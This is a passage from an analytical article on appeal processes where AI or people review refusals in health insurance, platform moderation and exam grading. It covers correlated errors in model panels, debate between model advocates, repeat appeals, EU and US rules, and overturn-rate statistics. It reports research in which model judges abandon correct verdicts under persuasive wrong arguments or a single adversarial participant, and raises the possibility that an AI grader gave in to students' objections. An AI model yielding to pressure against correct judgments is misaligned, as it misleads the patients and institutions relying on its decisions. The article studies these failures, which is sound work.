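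| Independent | 104 | 8 |
| 100 cases mislead everyone | 131 | 101 |
| All errors are shared | 200 | 200 |

A single reviewer would get 200 wrong, so the panel in the middle row is a clear improvement. But the first two models agree on most of the panel's remaining errors, so those cases never go to the third. Developers train language models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so even models from different companies likely share some errors. Three copies of one model are probably closer to the bottom row. An insurer that uses a panel should still check a sample of its unanimous decisions.

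The reviewers should vote before they see one another's verdicts. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite work by Kraidia and others in which a single adversarial participant made a group of models less accurate and more likely to agree on wrong answers.

### One model arguing each side

An insurer could also have one model argue for the refusal and another for the scan, with a third deciding. The appellant's own eloquence would then matter less, which would help a patient who has a good case but writes badly. Earlier research found that discussion could improve models' answers, but those models were cooperating, whereas these advocates would each be trying to win.

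Capable models can argue well for the wrong side. GPT-5.1 was among the hardest models to mislead in *Who Flips?*, yet it wrote 24% of the most effective wrong arguments, more than any other model. When the researchers used the most effective wrong argument for each question, models abandoned 61.5% of their right answers, up from 50.2%. Some models also refused to defend their assigned answer. The smallest Llama model refused 41% of the time and GPT-5.1 almost never did, so pairing models carelessly could leave one side without an advocate.

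Using the same model for both sides would make the contest more even. Requiring each advocate to quote the plan or the verified file for every factual claim would make it harder to invent facts. Even then, the correct answer may be harder to argue for than the wrong one, for example when an exception elsewhere makes the simple reading of a clause wrong.

Equal length limits are an easy precaution, although longer arguments are not always more persuasive. In Kim and Khashabi's conversations, models abandoned 45.2% of their right answers after a full argument and 34.3% after a shortened one. In *Who Flips?*, extending a wrong argument from one sentence to ten made two small Qwen models about 10 percentage points more likely to give way, but made the steadier models slightly less likely to. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict when their 21 judges compared two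 answers.

### When the reviewer needs to ask something

An adjudicator can ask for a missing fact in a conversation but not in a closed review. In letter (f), for example, the Tuesday visits to the clinic may or may not have been for physiotherapy. A reviewer that can only choose between two statements has to guess, so a sound appeal may fail because of one ambiguous sentence.

By asking questions in writing, the reviewer can recover most of what is lost by deciding outside the conversation. It should be able to answer that it cannot decide without a specific fact, and name that fact. It should ask only if the reply could change the outcome. If the plan excludes the scan altogether, for example, there is no reason to ask about the Tuesday visits.

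Asking "Did you complete six weeks of physiotherapy?" shows a dishonest patient what to say. It is better to ask "What treatment did you receive on those Tuesdays, who provided it, and what record do you have?", which an honest patient can answer just as easily and which gives the insurer details to check.

The reply should go through intake and verification like the original letter, because sending it straight to the reviewer would restart the conversation. A new session then decides the case on the complete file. This takes longer than a chat, and a patient who struggles with writing may need to answer by phone. A staff member can take that call and write down the facts, as long as someone else decides the appeal.

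## Repeat appeals, final decisions and human reviewers

A fresh session protects the review from pressure in the earlier conversation, but it also gives the appellant a new chance to win by mistake. Suppose a careful, unbiased reviewer wrongly reverses a correct refusal only 5% of the time. If each review is independent of the others, a patient whom the insurer rightly refused wins at least once in *n* attempts with probability

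*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

A patient has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 40% chance in ten. The chance rises even if the patient's argument doesn't improve, because the insurer stops reviewing after the first decision in the patient's favour.

Repeat appeals also help wrongly refused patients, but mostly in the early rounds. In an invented example, 300 sound and 900 unsound appeals arrive. At each review, 80% of the sound appeals and 5% of the unsound ones succeed, and everyone who loses resubmits the same material.

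| Attempt | Sound appeals | Unsound appeals | Corrective changes | Corrupting changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 300 | 900 | 240 | 45 |
| Second | 60 | 855 | 48 | 43 |
| Third | 12 | 812 | 10 | 41 |
| Fourth | 2 | 772 | 2 | 39 |

A second attempt still does slightly more good than harm here. By the third, about four in five changes replace a correct decision with a wrong one, because most people with a sound appeal have already won. If a missed scan does four times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the third attempt does about as much good as harm, and the fourth clearly does more harm than good.

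### Why real reviews are not independent

The 5% is an average over easy and hard cases. A reviewer may almost never get a clear case wrong, yet decide a borderline one almost at random. The table shows how much this matters when 1,000 people keep sending unsound appeals. In every row, 5% of them win on the first attempt.

| How the errors are spread | Winners within 3 attempts | Winners within 10 attempts |
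| --- | --- | --- |
| Every case has a 5% chance each time | 14% | 40% |
| 200 borderline cases have a 25% chance, the rest none | 12% | 19% |
| 100 borderline cases have a 50% chance, the rest none | 9% | 10% |
| The same 50 cases win every time | 5% | 5% |

Experiments on panels of AI judges suggest that errors do cluster. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

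*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)*

For *k* = 9 judges, the result is about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops and also found about 2.6 effective votes. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Using better models may not reduce the correlation, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models.

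If wrong reversals were correlated as strongly as the errors in Kohli's experiment, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 17% of the time instead of 40%. The within-family figure from *SynthAVE* gives about 13%. Both calculations use the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for chances that vary from case to case. These are rough estimates because neither study measured repeated appeals.

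An appellant can also make the reviews less alike by having a chatbot write ten different letters about the same facts, each with new wording for the reviewer to react to. An intake step that reduces all ten letters to the same list of claims removes most of that advantage.

Correlation also harms wrongly refused patients, because a second review of an unchanged file corrects fewer mistakes than the first table suggests.

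### Five limits and what they cost

An organisation can limit repeat appeals in several ways. Each creates a different problem for a patient whose clinic takes months to send a record.

| Limit | What it prevents | Cost when the proof arrives late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new appeal must name something new | Repeated draws on the same file | Small, if the patient knows to point out the record |
| An identical filing returns the stored decision | Letter (d) winning by chance | None if the software compares attachments, but serious if it compares only the letters |
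| Later reviews take all earlier outcomes into account | One lucky result outweighing many refusals | Old refusals may count against a record that no earlier reviewer saw |
| A time limit | Cases that never close | The patient may lose the whole case |
| One route to reopen for newly found evidence | Repeated reopening | A second late document has nowhere to go |

An argument that nobody answered should count as "something new". Google's *Misuse Policy* for its legal reporting forms tells people not to reopen closed cases without new evidence, a court order or additional grounds for review. Under a rule like that, a patient who lost with letter (c) could still send letter (e). The new material should also be relevant to the disputed rule, because anyone can add an irrelevant fact to an old letter.

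Counting earlier verdicts makes wrongful reversals much rarer. If reviews are independent and any one of three can reverse a correct refusal, the patient wins 14% of the time. If two of the three have to agree, the figure falls to 0.7%, though it would be higher if the reviewers' errors were correlated. Software can withhold the earlier verdicts until the reviewer has decided, so that they don't influence the new review, and then combine them with the new verdict. It should combine only verdicts on the same evidence, because nine refusals of a file without a clinic record should count for very little once the record is added.

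Of the five limits, a time limit is the hardest on someone waiting for proof. The insurer can soften it by letting the patient appeal before the record arrives, as long as the appeal is on time, names the record and shows that the clinic has received a request for it. The reopening route then serves people who did not know the record existed. A patient who was denied a scan may have another option, because the doctor can submit a new request when the facts change. A student who failed a course or a user who lost an account usually does not have that option.

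YouTube gives creators a year to appeal a channel termination and reviews one appeal per termination, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* (2025). Anyone who appeals again gets an automatic email pointing to the earlier rejection, which is useful only if the rejection explained what was wrong.

Some creators got another review despite the limit. In November 2025, after creators complained on social media about rejections that arrived within minutes, YouTube staff reviewed hundreds of posts and the related channels outside the usual process. They upheld the vast majority of the terminations and reversed a handful. Those few creators may well have deserved to win, but others with equally good cases and no audience did not get the extra review. An organisation that wants to catch such errors would do better to recheck a random sample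 of its closed cases.

A final refusal also does less damage if the appellant can go somewhere else. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets users take disputes to certified out-of-court bodies, and they can still go to court. The out-of-court route has worked poorly for YouTube users. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube had not sent it the content, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) shows that completed YouTube disputes took a median of 151 days in the first half of that year, and that the company implemented none of the verdicts against it.

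### Suspending the person

Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to stop processing complaints, for a reasonable period, from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn them first and assess each case individually, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The same rule covers notices, which are reports about other people's content.

A suspension also applies to a person's later cases, so it can block a sound appeal about a different decision. Under Google's policy on its legal forms, people who send large numbers of invalid requests can lose access even if they also file valid ones. Google then leaves their requests unread for six months, although they can appeal against the suspension. If an insurer applied this policy to a company that writes appeals for patients, the company's carelessness could shut out hundreds of people with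 good cases. The insurer could instead require the company to attach proof to each appeal.

Limiting appeals per case can make suspensions unnecessary. Google reported no suspensions for unfounded complaints on Maps and Play because those services do not allow repeat complaints. Google Shopping suspended 40,355 users in the first half of 2025.

The totals for the second half look much more dramatic. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the standardised reports from very large platforms, counts 1,654,304 suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints and 438 for unfounded notices. YouTube accounts for 1,516,915 of the suspensions for complaints, or 92%. The analysis concludes that platforms suspend far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded reports.

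That conclusion is doubtful because the YouTube figure may count appeals rather than people. In its report for the first half of the year, Google said that YouTube does not restrict users' ability to complain. The 114,362 suspensions it listed under "Ads on YouTube" were individual ad appeals that Google suspended or did not process. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds the figures for advertising and ordinary content where a platform gives no combined total, so the second-half figure could also consist mostly of ad appeals.

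The size of the number supports the same conclusion. YouTube received about 7 million complaints in the second half, or fewer than five for each reported suspension. If 1.5 million people had each filed unfounded complaints often enough to be suspended, they would probably have filed most of the complaints. This doesn't explain the thirteenfold rise from the first half, which could come from more appeals, stricter enforcement or a new way of counting.

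In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) audited eight platforms' reports for the same half-year and found problems with consistency or completeness at every platform, which is further reason for caution. YouTube, for instance, filed separate data for advertisements in three sections.

Even a reliable count would not show whether suspensions stop abuse or discourage good appeals. If only 2% of 1.5 million unread appeals were sound, about 30,000 people or businesses would have a good case and no answer. To find out, a platform could fully review a random sample of the appeals it closed unread and publish how many should have succeeded. It would also need to estimate how many people gave up after a warning, which is harder.

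### When the law requires a person

Article 20(6) of the DSA, as reproduced by Prighter, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This clearly rules out an appeal system with nobody in charge, but it is less clear whether a person must read every complaint or whether staff could supervise an AI adjudicator by checking samples and handling the difficult cases.

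The difference matters on a large platform. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. If a person spent five minutes on each, that would take about 1,400 full-time staff, assuming each works 900 hours in six months. That is more than a third of the 3,738 moderators TikTok later reported for the region. Thirty seconds each would take about 140 people, but few could read a policy, a post and an appeal properly in that time.

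Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applies to first decisions as well as appeals. It gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Refusing someone a scan would probably count as significant, while deleting one comment often would not.

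US health insurance is subject to several overlapping rules. In most employer plans, federal regulations require appeals to go to a reviewer who did not make the first decision, does not work under the person who did, and gives that decision no deference. If the case depends on medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a suitable health professional. Patients who lose can often take a medical dispute to an independent outside reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled people, must have a physician or other qualified professional review denials based on medical necessity. Since 2025, California has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and has left those decisions to licensed professionals.

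These rules specify who must take part, but a physician may technically comply with some of them by signing an AI's draft after a glance.

### Which appeals to send to people

An organisation that cannot have people read every case needs a way to pick the ones where human review will help most. *Jagged Judges* compared three tests for predicting which verdicts would change under pressure. All three need few resources and are run before any challenge.

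| Test | Average strength of correlation with later changes |
| --- | --- |
| How many of nine models agree | 0.59 |
| Whether one model repeats its answer | 0.42 |
| Whether one model keeps its answer when two arguments swap places | 0.37 |

The more models agreed at the start, the less often challenges changed the verdict. This held in all 84 combinations of task and challenge, though the relationship was almost zero in one. Repeating one model might do better than 0.42 in practice, because the researchers used settings that keep its answers as constant as possible. Repeating one model is also much cheaper than running nine.

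Kohli's experiment helps with predicting error, which is different from predicting instability. On the 319 pairs where all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72% of all pairs, but on only about 63% of the 681 pairs where the models split. If every split case had gone to a person, about 250 of the panel's 280 errors would have reached a reviewer, but so would over two-thirds of all cases. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the models should split less often on an ordinary workload.

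All the models agreed on the remaining 29 wrong answers, so people should also review a random sample of unanimous cases. High stakes are another reason to involve a person, particularly when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a cancer treatment that cannot wait. Other reasons are a rule that calls for discretion about hardship, or a disputed fact that someone can settle only by phoning a clinic.

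The number of messages an appellant has sent should not be a reason to refer the case to a human reviewer. If the tenth angry letter reaches a person and the first does not, patients will learn to send ten. An urgent medical fact should get the same attention whether it appears in the first letter or the tenth.

### Where human reviewers go wrong

One advantage of adding people rather than another model is that people's mistakes overlap less. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models provided 2.2 to 2.5.

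Some of that advantage disappears if the person reads the AI's answer first, which is the danger Mello and colleagues see in insurance reviews. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 70% of wrong refusals. If the same reviewer accepts the AI's draft without checking it in half the cases, the figure drops to 35%, even though a person has signed every file. An insurer can guard against this by having the reviewer record a decision and a reason before seeing the draft. This takes longer than approving a draft, which is probably why organisations are tempted to show the draft first.

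People may also give more to those who ask more. In *Ask and You Shall Receive*, Li and Zafar (2023) used records from a large US public university and found that male students were 18.6% more likely than female students to receive a favourable grade change from an instructor. Surveys showed that regrade requests were common and that, among students who asked, men asked more often. In an experiment with real money, men were also willing to pay more for the chance to ask.

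This is good evidence that the outcome depends partly on who asks, but weaker evidence that instructors yield to persistence. Some of the grade changes probably corrected real marking errors, in which case the main injustice is to students whose exams were mismarked in the same way but who didn't ask for a regrade. Other changes may have gone to students who just kept asking. Instructors can address the first problem by correcting a marking error for everyone who took the exam, and the second by requiring students who ask again to name something the first regrade missed.

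Repeated appeals also raise the chance of approval when the reviewers are people. A patient who phones an insurer ten times may speak to ten different employees, and needs only one of them to say yes. Each employee should be able to see what the others decided and why, and should change the decision only in response to a new fact or an unanswered argument.

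## What appeal outcomes show in moderation, insurance and grading

Organisations usually summarise closed appeals by the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that they reverse. A high rate can have several causes, though many people read it as an error rate. If an insurer reverses 60% of the refusals that patients appeal against, it may be getting most of its refusals wrong. It may also be that patients appeal only when they have a good case, that they send documents the insurer had never seen, or that the reviewer gives in too easily.

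In every row of this invented example, an insurer refuses 10,000 scans, 1,000 patients appeal and 600 of them win.

| Explanation | Wrong refusals among the 10,000 | Sound appeals among the 1,000 | Corrective changes | Corrupting changes | Wrong refusals that nobody appealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless first decisions | 6,000 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 5,400 |
| Well-chosen appeals | 700 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 100 |
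| Missing documents | 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Lenient reviewer | 500 | 50 | 50 | 550 | 450 |

An insurer whose AI makes careless first decisions should repair or replace it. If the appeals are well chosen, the insurer can leave things mostly as they are. If documents were missing, the AI applied the plan correctly to every file it had, and the insurer should ask for records earlier. With a lenient reviewer, hearing appeals raises the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 1,000.

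The same point in symbols is

*overturn rate = s × g + (1 − s) × y*

where *s* is the share of appeals that are sound, *g* is the share of sound appeals that succeed and *y* is the share of unsound appeals that succeed. Publishing the overturn rate gives outsiders one equation with three unknowns. A low rate is no easier to read, since an insurer can get one by deciding well the first time or by approving its own refusals without looking.

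### Reversals by the platforms themselves

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users challenged in two years, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission. The Commission presents this as a success for users' rights, while a critic could present it as evidence of almost 50 million mistakes in the original decisions. Both interpretations depend on the second decisions being right.

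Platforms first had to use a standard reporting template for the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from those reports that platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, though the rate varied widely between services.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
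| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

Google Search received 17.8 million complaints, more than any of these, but disclosed no outcomes. The filings give no reason for the high rates for shopping services. One might be that sellers have income at stake and can prove their point with an invoice. Some sellers may also get a faulty listing back after fixing it, which could count as a reversal even though the first decision was right.

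TikTok grants appeals at almost five times YouTube's rate, but the platforms' own figures suggest that its automated moderation is more accurate. Both platforms must report precision, the share of posts their automated systems acted on that really broke the rules. Trujillo and colleagues list 97.6% for TikTok and 86.4% for ordinary content on YouTube. YouTube may receive weaker appeals than TikTok, or it may be more reluctant to admit mistakes. Its 1.5 million suspensions for unfounded complaints explain little of the gap in appeal rates. If those were all single complaints that YouTube counted in the total and never granted, leaving them out would raise its rate only to about 12%.

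TikTok's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative. If 2.4% of them were wrong, as its precision figure implies, it made 6.2 million mistakes. Yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal, and some of the people it wronged surely never appealed. Part of the difference could come from complaints about posts that TikTok had left up, or from errors by human moderators, whose decisions the precision figure excludes. TikTok may also reverse many correct decisions, or its precision figure may be too high.

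A change in definitions adds to the confusion. TikTok's *Our fifth transparency report on content moderation in Europe* (2025) gave the company's accuracy as 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The standardised report for the next half-year gave 91.8%. A tenfold rise in the error rate within six months is unlikely, so the two figures probably measure different things.

Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary view that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaks the law, partly because users could not add explanations or evidence to an appeal. If the Commission is right about this, new evidence cannot account for many of Meta's reversals. When the second reviewer sees the same post as the first and the rules allow only one answer, every reversal means that one of the two reviewers was wrong,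 but the overturn rate doesn't show which.

An overturn rate can't show how well AI decides either. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automated systems made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of that year. The share was 99% for spam, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. A single overturn rate for Facebook therefore mixes software's spam filtering with people's judgements about bullying. The EU's public database of individual decisions does little to help outsiders separate the two. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram had labelled none of their entries there as fully automated, despite describing extensive automation in their reports.

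### Outside dispute bodies and default rulings

In the second half of 2025, the certified out-of-court bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* suggests that the cases that reach this stage may be stronger, or that platforms judge themselves too generously. But platforms probably lost many of these disputes because they often don't send the bodies anything to review.

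The yearly figures from one large body show how this works. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform's decision followed the platform's own policies, taking human rights into account. It asks the platform for the disputed content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may rule for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

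- In 1,714, the centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision.
- In 1,193, it reviewed the content and upheld the decision.
- In the other 7,378, or 72%, it ruled by default.

The platforms lost 59% of the cases that someone reviewed. Counting default decisions would raise the figure to 88%, but nobody at the centre had checked the content in those cases against a rule.

Meta's failure to send the content in a dispute is weak evidence that the suspension was wrong, although a court might infer from a party's silence that the evidence was bad for that party. Meta sent the content for fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, so it sent nothing in about 98% of them. If a third of these suspensions were wrong and Meta withheld the content in every one of those cases, it would still have withheld it in about 97% of the rest, so the likelihood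 ratio of its silence would be only 1.03.

Default rulings show how well a platform cooperates. Appeals Centre Europe says that platforms sometimes cannot find the content, send only the text of the user's profile, or argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside the law. A user who wins by default may see no change, because the rulings are not binding.

The 59% is also an average of very different disputes.

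| What the user wanted | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal of a post the platform had left up | About 2,160 | 63% |
| Return of their own post | About 590 | 52% |
| Return of their account | Under 150 | 35% |

Most of the reviewed cases involve posts that are still online, because the centre can open these from a link when the platform sends nothing, which it can't do with deleted posts. The 59% therefore mostly measures failures to remove posts, and the 52% is more relevant to a user who wants a deleted post back. Even the 35% for accounts is uncertain, because the platforms may have sent content mainly when it was easy to find or supported their decision.

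Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, partly to document hate speech, and won 68% of them. Without their cases, the overall success rate would be about 54%. Experienced organisations choosing clear examples will win more often than people upset about a single post, though this doesn't make the organisations' complaints any less valid.

The results are more useful when split by whether the platform removed the post or left it up. In disputes over restricted goods, such as drugs or weapons, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of 19 decisions to leave a post up, which suggests that platforms remove too much in this area. For hate speech, it overturned 70% of decisions to leave a post up and 45% of removals, so platforms seem to make mistakes in both directions.

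A second dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, has higher figures. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. Eder, Russo and colleagues report these numbers in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, and two of them work for User Rights. In cases where platforms should have sent the restricted content, the body made 66% of its decisions because information was missing, nearly all in the user's favour. The platform changed its decision early on in 35.8% of completed cases, which ended them. Platforms may have recognised their mistakes, or may have found it cheaper to restore a post than to argue about it.

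The gap between 59% and 72.1% could come from different cases or different standards. Users choose which body to approach and platforms cover the costs, so a body known for siding with users could attract more work. The reports contain no evidence that this happens, but a sample of cases that both bodies decided independently would help rule it out.

### Refused care in the United States

In the United States, Medicare Advantage insurers overturn a far larger share of their appealed decisions than most social media platforms do. In 2024, these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval before treatment, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7%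 of the appealed denials.

That makes roughly 470,000 appeals, 380,000 of them successful, and leaves 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged. If every reversal was right, at least 9% of all denials were wrong, and the figure would rise to 98% if every unchallenged denial was also wrong. The true figure could be anywhere in between, or below 9% if some reversals were mistakes.

KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, as with letter (a). Differences between insurers partly fit this explanation. Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, overturned 51.0% of appealed denials, compared with 95.5% at Centene. A company whose doctors and reviewers share records should have fewer missing documents. But people appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, so its appeals may differ in other ways too.

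Success rates also vary by type of care. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, reviewers in 2022 overturned 63.9% of appealed denials for medical equipment and related supplies, but only 26.3% for ambulance transport. Appeals over some drugs succeed even less often. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* found persistently low success rates at outside review for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The most common reason for refusing them had become that they were prescribed for an unapproved use. A patient can have an obvious medical need for such a drug and still lose because the plan's rules exclude that use.

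A newer KFF analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), reports a lower figure for Medicare Advantage, with the largest insurers overturning 67% of appealed denials in 2025. The two figures come from different data, so the lower one does not show that first decisions improved or that reviewers became stricter. The 67% covers only six large insurers and non-urgent requests. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals behind their percentages, so KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members.

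Weighting insurers by membership can greatly change the average overturn rate. Suppose insurer A has 10 million members, hears 10,000 appeals and overturns 40% of the denials, while insurer B has 5 million members, hears 90,000 appeals and overturns 90%. Overall, 85% of the appeals succeed, but the average weighted by members is 57%. Kaiser overturned 40% in 2025, and if it still receives few appeals, it lowers the newer average by more than its share of appeals would justify.

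In the same data, the overturn rate was 47% for Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, and 43% for plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Procedure may explain part of the difference from Medicare Advantage. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more closely. It might also make them give in to avoid the trouble, and either response would raise the overturn rate.

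"Overturn rate" has no fixed meaning in this field. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, studied bills for care that patients had already received. Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied 10.5% of claims for professional services, later overturned 60.8% of those denials and ultimately refused 4.1% of claims. These figures are consistent only if the 60.8% is a share of all denials, whether or not anyone filed a formal appeal. Calculated the same way, KFF's 80.7% overturn rate for 2024 would be about 9%.

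Many denied claims need only a corrected form. InsuranceNewsNet's *Low income patients experience greatest financial burden from health insurance claim denials* describes a study of 51,299 denied claims in which about two in five denials came from billing mistakes by the provider or processing errors by the insurer. The researchers had assumed that patients were contesting the denials, then realised that doctors' offices might be responsible for many of the challenges. If so, a high overturn rate may partly reflect which clinics have good billing staff.

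### Outside review in New York and AI's part in denials

New York publishes the results of external appeals, in which independent clinicians review cases that the insurer has usually refused twice. Rahim and colleagues analysed these results in JAMA in 2026. The reviewers overturned 38% of denials in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive, and the number of appeals also rose. Over the whole period, they overturned 46.7% of 51,394 denials, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*.

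These results are better evidence of mistakes than an insurer's own reversals, because the reviewers don't work for the insurer and have no need to avoid a later appeal. But the researchers assumed each reversal was correct. One of them, Joseph Dov Bruch, acknowledged that reviewers may receive information the insurer never had.

The study did not examine why the rate rose. A change in the kinds of cases could explain part of it. Reviewers overturned 78.4% of the 6,469 denials of home healthcare, and the rate for everything else works out at about 42%. If home healthcare made up a growing share of the appeals, that would have raised the overall rate. But it accounted for only one case in eight overall, so it probably doesn't explain the whole 15-point rise. Insurers may also have made worse decisions, or patients may have prepared better appeals.

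Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* reports that a study of four states from 2019 to 2023 found a similar rate of 46%. This only partly confirms the earlier figure, since 33,259 of the study's 51,236 cases also came from New York.

The rise in New York came as insurers were adopting more AI, and doctors and hospitals report growing denials over the same period, according to Healthcare Dive. None of the overturn rates separates denials involving AI from those people made alone, so they cannot show whether AI caused the rise. AI could also have raised the rate by helping patients write appeals.

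Fast decisions are also weak evidence about AI. The median insurer response time for a standard request in 2025 was about one day, which KFF thinks partly reflects greater use of AI and electronic systems. But insurers approve most requests, and software may be issuing the easy approvals while people handle the refusals. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using AI or similar technology. Those counts would help, but a higher overturn rate for AI denials would not necessarily mean that AI made more mistakes. If insurers used AI mainly where a required document was missing, many of its correct denials would later be overturned because of new evidence.

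### A course in which AI marked the exams and heard the appeals

A programming course at Gebze Technical University in Turkey used AI both to mark students' work and to review their appeals. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes the tool, AI-PAT, which marked about 850 quizzes and exam papers. A student who disagreed with a mark filled in a form. A language model then reviewed the mark, using the question, the marking scheme, the student's answer, the first evaluation and the student's objection.

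Of 185 appeals, 137 (74%) changed the mark. The average mark across all appealed papers rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100. Among the papers whose marks changed, the average rise was about 17 points. Quiz marks rose by 14.8 points on average, compared with 5.7 for the midterm and 7.5 for the final exam. The quizzes usually had a single question.

Aytutuldu and colleagues take the changes as a sign that the first marking needs work. That is plausible, since some students complained of getting no credit for partly correct answers. But the study reports no independent marking of the appealed papers, and the model saw the student's objection when it reconsidered. The figures could therefore result from the model correcting real mistakes or giving in to students' objections.

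Ordinary inconsistency could also have produced part of the rise. Suppose 100 students all deserve 50, and a marker randomly gives half of them 40 and the other half 60. The 50 students with 40 appeal. A second marker ignores their objections and also marks at random, leaving 25 of them at 40 and raising 25 to 60. Half the appeals succeed and the appellants' average rises by 10 points, but every mark is still 10 points off what the student deserved.

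Marking in the course was inconsistent. When two models marked the same 73 final exams, GPT-4o gave an average of 36.1 and Gemini 43.6. The 7.5-point difference equals the average gain from an appeal.

Two human markers graded one question on 30 of the final exams, but not as a check on the appeals. Their average marks were about 7 and 9 out of 15, and they agreed only weakly on individual papers. An independent check of the appeals would therefore have needed at least two people and a way to settle their differences. The university could also have had the model mark the appealed papers again without the objections. If the marks had risen just as much, the students' arguments could not have been the cause.

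Despite the high success rate, 43 of 49 students surveyed at the end of the course opposed using the tool in future, and none expressed confidence in its fairness.

### People who never appeal

Appeals mostly reveal decisions that were too strict. A student who got 70 for an answer worth 50 doesn't appeal, and neither does a patient whose insurer paid for an unnecessary scan. In moderation, appeals can also reveal decisions that were too lenient, because the person who reported a post can challenge a decision to leave it up. An insurer or university that adjusted its AI using only successful appeals would gradually make it more generous, even if it hadn't been too strict to begin with.

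Even people with good reason to appeal usually don't. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. With so few appeals, a small change in who files them could change the overturn rate a lot, even if insurers made decisions the same way as before.

People who don't appeal are probably not a random group. In Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board*, a researcher says that minorities and sicker patients are less likely to win appeals because the process involves so much red tape. People who expect to lose also have less reason to appeal. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medical claim denial disparities across payers and safety net providers* reports that insurers initially denied 18.3% of inpatient claims from safety-net providers,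 which treat many poor and uninsured patients, compared with 14.7% from other providers. Insurers also overturned fewer of the safety-net denials.

These differences can make overturn rates misleading in comparisons between groups. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 patients in a rich district and 100 in a poor one. In the rich district, 40 of them appeal and 36 win. In the poor one, 5 appeal and 4 win. The overturn rates are fairly similar, at 90% and 80%, but 64 patients in the rich district and 96 in the poor one go without care they should have had.

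### Records that would tell the explanations apart

Most of the missing information would cost little to collect while a case is open:

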